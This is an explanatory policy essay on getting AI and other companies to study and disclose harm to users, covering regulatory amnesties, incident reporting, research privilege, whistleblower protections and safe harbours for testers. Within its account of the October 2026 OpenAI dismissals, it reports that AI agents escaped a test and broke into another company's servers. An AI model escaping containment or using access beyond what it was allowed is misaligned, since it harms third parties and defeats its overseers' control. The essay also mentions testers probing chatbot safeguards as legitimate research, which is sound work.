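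In May 2026 the European Commission fined the shopping platform Temu €200 million for a weak assessment that relied on general information about online shopping instead of evidence about Temu's own service. According to the Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026), an independent organisation bought and tested products from Temu, and a very high percentage of the selected chargers failed basic safety tests. The decision came 19 months after the Commission opened its case.

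The fine shows that a regulator can tell a poor assessment from a good one, at least when it can collect its own evidence. But it can't measure users' loneliness through test purchases. To challenge an assessment of well-being, it needs the company's data or research by outsiders, so a duty to study harm works better alongside a right to access data.

Publication helps too, because outsiders can find flaws in a method without having the data. TikTok's 2025 assessment gave a single set of ratings to a broad category that included long sessions, social comparison and repeated exposure to similar videos. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) points out that TikTok supported its final rating with figures on videos it had removed for breaking its rules. But TikTok's main safeguard against rabbit holes deals with videos that break no rules, so those figures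 don't measure whether the safeguard works.

A better rule would specify the smallest harm a study must be able to detect. If the law required Finch to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 12%, it would need about 3,800 users in each group. Finch would also have to publish its margin of error. In the trial of 400 users, that margin would be about six percentage points either way, so a result of no difference would not rule out harm to hundreds of thousands of its 10 million users.

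Companies know more than regulators about how to run such studies, but regulators can decide how much harm is worth detecting without choosing the method. Finch could easily recruit 7,600 people for a study, but a developer with only 5,000 users could not, so the law would have to exempt small companies or let several of them share one.

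## Protection for companies and staff who report harm

Even if its study is well designed, Finch would still be harmed by publishing bad news. Under the formula, Finch runs its trial and publishes the result if that harm is halved. Governments can lessen the harm by reducing penalties for companies that report themselves, keeping reports confidential, giving safety research legal privilege, or protecting employees who speak up. The United States has tried the first three with chemical companies, pilots and hospitals.

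### An amnesty for chemical companies

By 1990 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) suspected that chemical companies were holding studies they should have reported under the Toxic Substances Control Act. Some companies had found serious effects in animals, weighed them against other evidence and decided that the risk was unproven. But the law required them to report such results without waiting for proof. Companies complained that the penalties were high enough to discourage anyone from searching old files.

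EPA's *Registration and Agreement for TSCA Section 8(e) Compliance Audit Program* (1991) set out a one-time offer. A company that signed up had to search its files and hand over every study it should have reported. It would pay $15,000 for each study of effects in humans and $6,000 for any other, up to $1 million. A company with only animal studies would reach that limit at its 167th and pay nothing for the rest. Outside the programme, the maximum penalty was $25,000 a day, so a single study handed in a year late could cost about $9 million.

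The offer had limits. Each study a company submitted counted as a violation, which could increase its penalty if it broke the same rule again. EPA could still seek ordinary penalties for a study the company had wrongly decided not to submit. The agreement settled only EPA's civil claims under the reporting rule, so it did not protect companies from lawsuits by people the chemicals had injured. Companies could keep trade secrets out of the public copies but had to justify each claim of confidentiality.

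Chemical companies turned in more than 10,000 studies under the amnesty in 1991 and 1992, according to *Unreasonable Risk*, a critical account of how EPA regulates chemicals. EPA's *Notification of Substantial Risk of Injury to Health and the Environment* reports that 123 companies had settled by 1996, and that the agency received 25,222 initial notices of substantial risk between 1977 and December 2025. If each study counts as roughly one notice, about two-fifths of those notices came from the amnesty.

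It is much harder to say whether harm fell. Many companies told EPA that they had responded to the data in their notices by warning workers and customers, changing labels, or stopping production temporarily or permanently. EPA does not say how many, and a notice does not automatically lead to regulation.

The amnesty also missed some of the most important evidence. DuPont settled under the amnesty in 1996 without handing over data from 1981 showing that the Teflon chemical PFOA had passed from pregnant workers to their babies. EPA first saw the data in 2001, when a lawyer who was suing DuPont sent it in. EPA (2005) calculated a theoretical maximum penalty of $183.8 million for withholding the data for those two decades, compared with $15,000 under the amnesty. DuPont maintained that the data only confirmed what animal studies had shown. It may have believed that, but the data would also have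 helped people suing the company, and the amnesty gave no protection from their lawsuits.

The amnesty's unclear terms caused another problem. EPA also accused DuPont of failing to report PFOA in people's drinking water. By then EPA had spent five years issuing notices, waivers and amendments about the amnesty, and a judge said she had "great difficulty making sense" of them. EPA feared she might decide that it had already forgiven the violation, so it agreed to seek a smaller penalty on that charge. DuPont eventually agreed to pay $16.5 million, with $10.25 million in penalties and the rest for environmental projects, according to *Consent Agreement and Proposed Final Order* (Nakayama, 2005).

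### Later relief for companies that report themselves

In 1995 EPA made a broader and more lasting offer to companies that found, disclosed and corrected their own environmental violations. The interim version allowed EPA to cut the punitive part of a penalty by up to 75% for companies that met most of the conditions. EPA (1995) also promised not to recommend criminal charges against companies that acted in good faith if no serious harm had occurred. But *EPA Sets Corporate Audit Policy* (Shanoff, 1995) explains that EPA refused to treat companies' audits as privileged. EPA also denied relief for repeated violations and violations that had caused actual harm.

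*Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004) compared violations that companies voluntarily reported to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) with those the agency found through ordinary enforcement. The reported violations were typically minor, and more often concerned missing paperwork than pollution.

Self-reporting worked better when EPA pursued one specific, easily counted failure. Many factories had not reported their nitrate releases. Nearly 600 companies agreed to audit more than 1,000 facilities and paid about $1.4 million in total, or roughly $2,300 each. Companies went from completing 60% of nitrate reporting to completing 98%, according to EPA's *EPCRA Enforcement Results*. This increase in reporting does not show that factories released less.

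For AI developers, the 1991 amnesty is a better model than the 1995 policy. An adverse finding suggests that a product has already harmed some users, so a rule that denies relief whenever harm has occurred would exclude the studies that matter most. Under the amnesty, companies paid more when they submitted evidence of harm to people, but they could still submit it.

### Why pilots report their own mistakes

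In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington, DC, hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a crew from another airline had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. That airline had warned its own pilots, but nobody had warned pilots at other airlines.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a national reporting scheme. Pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA has received the reports since 1976. FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) invites pilots, air traffic controllers, flight attendants, mechanics and anyone else to describe problems and near misses. NASA removes identifying details before it shares what it has learned, and FAA rules forbid using these reports to punish the people who sent them.

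A pilot who files a report also gets some protection if the FAA learns of the mistake in another way. The FAA can still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it waives the punishment, as the law firm Shackelford explains. The mistake must have been inadvertent, the pilot must have had no violations in the previous five years, and the report must normally arrive within ten days. The protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes, and if someone reports one, NASA forwards the report to the authorities with the person's name on it.

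NASA has received well over a million reports. Flying has become far safer since 1976, and large US passenger airlines went from February 2009 to January 2025 without a crash that killed more than one person. The reports probably helped, because they revealed confusing charts and procedures before anyone died. But airlines also installed equipment that warns of terrain and other aircraft, and nobody can separate the two effects. Counting reports doesn't resolve this either, because the number can rise when pilots make more mistakes or when they admit to more of them.

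### Privilege for hospital safety data

Hospitals feared that a patient's lawyer would obtain any frank account of an error. The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 lets a hospital send reports and analyses of errors to a specialist body called a patient safety organisation. The material then becomes privileged, with narrow exceptions such as some criminal cases. The Act also forbids hospitals from punishing staff who report in good faith.

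Congress kept medical records, bills and other original documents outside the privilege. A patient who received the wrong drug can still obtain the chart and question the nurse, but cannot obtain the hospital's analysis of why the error happened. The supreme courts of Kentucky and Florida also refused to protect reports that state law already required hospitals to produce. A law that required Finch to study its users and also made the research privileged would need to specify which rule prevailed.

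The US health department's inspector general found that 59% of general hospitals worked with a patient safety organisation by 2019, and that 80% of those hospitals said the organisation's feedback had helped prevent further harm. But measured harm fell only slightly between October 2008, just before the system began operating fully, and October 2018. Reviewers for the inspector general found that the share of hospital patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, who suffered some harm during their stay went from 27% to 25%. Hospitals might have done worse without the Act, but there is no sign of a large benefit.

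In the 2008 sample, hospitals' own reporting systems missed 86% of the events that harmed patients, partly because staff did not recognise them as harm. Privilege can reduce the fear of lawsuits, but it does not help staff recognise harm.

### What would work for chatbots

The three programmes dealt with different kinds of bad news, and chatbot research resembles one of them more than the others.

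| Field | What people report | Who can recognise it | Who is in danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemicals | A study with a worrying result | The company's scientists | Workers, neighbours and customers |
| Aviation | One mistake or near miss | The pilot | The pilot and everyone else on board |
| Hospitals | One error or injury | Staff, and sometimes the patient | The patient |
| Chatbots | A pattern across many users | Someone who compares groups of users | Users |

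A pilot knows within minutes that the plane descended too early, and is also at risk of dying in a crash. Nobody at Finch sees a user slowly lose touch with friends, and the managers who leave the memory feature on don't suffer the loneliness it may cause. A ten-day reporting deadline would also make little sense for harm that builds up over a year. Finch's researchers could count the ten days from when they got the trial's result, but only if Finch had run a trial.

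Chemical companies, like Finch, learned of harm from studies that they could choose not to disclose. An amnesty could give AI developers six months to hand over past research on users, paying a fixed amount per study up to a total limit. It would need a clear list of what counts, since developers could argue, as DuPont did, that a disputed finding adds nothing new. It would also have to be offered only once, because a company that expected another amnesty could wait for it.

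But the United States has no general duty for AI developers to report research on users, so regulators have no penalty for failing to report that they could waive. State attorneys general could promise lower penalties under consumer protection law to companies that report harm, and the European Commission could do the same for services that the Digital Services Act covers. Neither could stop private lawsuits. If most of Finch's expected loss came from families suing, a lower penalty from a regulator would not reduce the cost of publishing much.

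The more useful lesson from aviation is that reports should go to a body with no power to fine companies. It could collect findings from several developers, remove the companies' names and warn the whole industry that, for example, memory features seem to isolate some users. A similar warning would have helped the pilots who flew into the mountain. This arrangement would work less well for a researcher who reports alone, because so few people may have read the study that the company could guess who sent it. The public would also learn about a type of feature but not which product to avoid.

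### Whether privilege would have hidden Meta's research

A legal privilege for research on users would make it less risky for companies to look for harm, but critics could reply that it would have kept Meta's research from the juries that found against the company in March 2026. Supporters could point to the hospital system, where only the analysis is privileged and the facts stay open. Under the same rule, a plaintiff could still obtain the conversation logs, the survey answers and the memory feature's launch date in Finch's case, but not Finch's report.

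This division suits hospitals better than chatbots. A patient's chart usually shows what went wrong, but a Finch user could read all their own conversations and never discover that the memory feature left more people with nobody to confide in, because that was found only by analysing the answers. A plaintiff's expert could repeat the analysis if a court ordered Finch to hand over the data, but few families could pay for it, and they would first have to know that the trial existed. They would also lose the best evidence that Finch knew about the danger, which they need to win punitive damages.

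Privilege can also cancel the benefit of reduced penalties. If it cut the chance of a hidden finding getting out from 20% to 5%, hiding the finding would cost Finch 0.05 × 40 = 2 on average. The trial would then be worth 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × (5 − 2) − 0.3 = 2.0 if Finch planned to hide bad news, but only 1.1 if it planned to publish, even if a safe harbour had halved the cost of publishing to 5. Finch would study and fix the product, which would help users, but it would not disclose the finding.

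A better rule could extend privilege to emails in which staff speculate about a cause, argue over a method or call a colleague's plan reckless, but not to the research question, data, method or findings. Finch's lawyers would have less reason to worry about careless wording. The rule could require Finch to publish the findings within six months to keep the privilege, and Finch would lose it if it told the public something the findings contradicted. Under such a rule, juries could still have seen Facebook's numbers on teenage girls, though perhaps not its researchers' argument about what those numbers meant.

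### What the law protects employees for reporting

If the company hides a finding anyway, the public may learn of it only if an employee reports it. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, bars developers of the most advanced models from retaliating against certain employees who report danger to the state attorney general, a federal authority or someone inside the company with the power to act. The largest developers must also give employees a way to report anonymously within the company.

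California's AI law protects fewer whistleblowers than its publicity suggested. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. As passed, the law covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so a psychologist who studies loneliness at an AI company might not qualify.

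A bigger obstacle is that SB 53 protects employees only if they have reasonable cause to believe either that the developer is breaking that law or that it is creating a specific and substantial danger through a "catastrophic risk". The law defines that as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident such as an attack with a biological weapon. A chatbot that left 200,000 people with nobody to confide in would not meet the definition, because the harm would come from millions of separate conversations. Even 60 suicides among users in different places would probably not count as one incident.

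Older California law fills part of the gap by protecting employees who report suspected lawbreaking to the government or a superior. If Finch advertised its memory feature as a cure for loneliness, a researcher who had read the March report could report the advertising as deceptive. The researcher would find it harder to name a law Finch had broken if the company had said nothing about loneliness.

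The proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, is broader. It would protect contractors as well as employees, and would cover reports about a substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security. Evidence that a chatbot worsened psychosis could fit that description. Evidence of a small average rise in loneliness would be less likely to qualify, because a company could dispute that the danger was substantial or specific. The bill would also stop companies from using contracts to remove these rights, and would let a dismissed employee seek reinstatement and double back pay.

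Rights like these are hard to use. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects employees who report corporate fraud, and they too must start with a complaint to the Labor Department. The law professor Richard Moberly found that the department's investigators sided with the employee in fewer than 4% of cases in that law's first three years. Some of those complaints may have been weak, but an employee who knew the odds might still say nothing. Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill would clearly protect someone who gave documents to a newspaper, as Frances Haugen did.

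### The October 2026 dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI's dismissal of Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni shows how hard it can be to tell retaliation from ordinary discipline. OpenAI said that "a thorough investigation found they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not say publicly what the three had shared.

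The researchers dispute that explanation. Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with the outside evaluator METR, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate a July incident in which OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test and broke into the servers of another company, Hugging Face. Korbak replied that talking to METR was his job, and said he received no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring. The researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups said he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

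Both accounts could be partly true. A company has good reason to control information about security, and a researcher can break a confidentiality rule while trying to make a product safer. Outsiders would need to see the messages to METR and the relevant policies to judge whether OpenAI treated the three fairly.

SB 53 might not help them even if their account is right, because it protects reports to public authorities and to certain people inside the company, and METR is neither. A developer can therefore bring in an outside evaluator while its own staff are unsure how freely they may speak to it. A written agreement with the evaluator could list what employees may share and forbid retaliation for sharing it. This dispute was not about research on users, but such an agreement would be just as useful for psychologists studying ChatGPT's users.

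The three say the dismissals have left other staff afraid to speak. That could be true whoever was right, because an employee who has found something worrying in users' conversations can't see the evidence against the three either, and may decide it is safest to keep quiet.

### Safe harbours for outside testers

People outside a company can face retaliation too. An AI developer's terms of service usually forbid attempts to get around a model's safeguards, so a researcher who pretends to be a suicidal teenager to see how a chatbot responds may lose their account or receive a legal threat. In March 2024 more than 350 researchers, lawyers and others signed an open letter asking AI companies to promise not to sue over research done in good faith (a legal safe harbour) or suspend researchers' accounts for it (a technical safe harbour).

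Computer security offers a precedent. Many software companies promise not to sue people who find a flaw and report it privately before making it public, and since 2022 the US Justice Department has had a policy of not prosecuting good-faith research on security flaws. That policy does not stop companies from suing, and it does not clearly cover a researcher who tests whether a chatbot encourages dependence.

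A safe harbour for testing would help researchers find some harmful behaviour but not measure its effects on users. A researcher could run 1,000 simulated conversations and find that Finch's chatbot discouraged users from phoning a friend, but the simulations would not show whether real users became isolated. To support research on real users, a safe harbour would also have to protect people who collect chat histories from consenting users or recruit them for a trial. Otherwise a chatbot developer could remove psychologists' accounts, as Facebook did to researchers in 2021.

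The promise should cover only researchers who protect users' privacy, get consent from anyone they study and give the developer a fixed period, perhaps 90 days, to fix a dangerous fault before they publish. An independent body should decide who is acting in good faith, because a developer could use that decision to exclude its critics.
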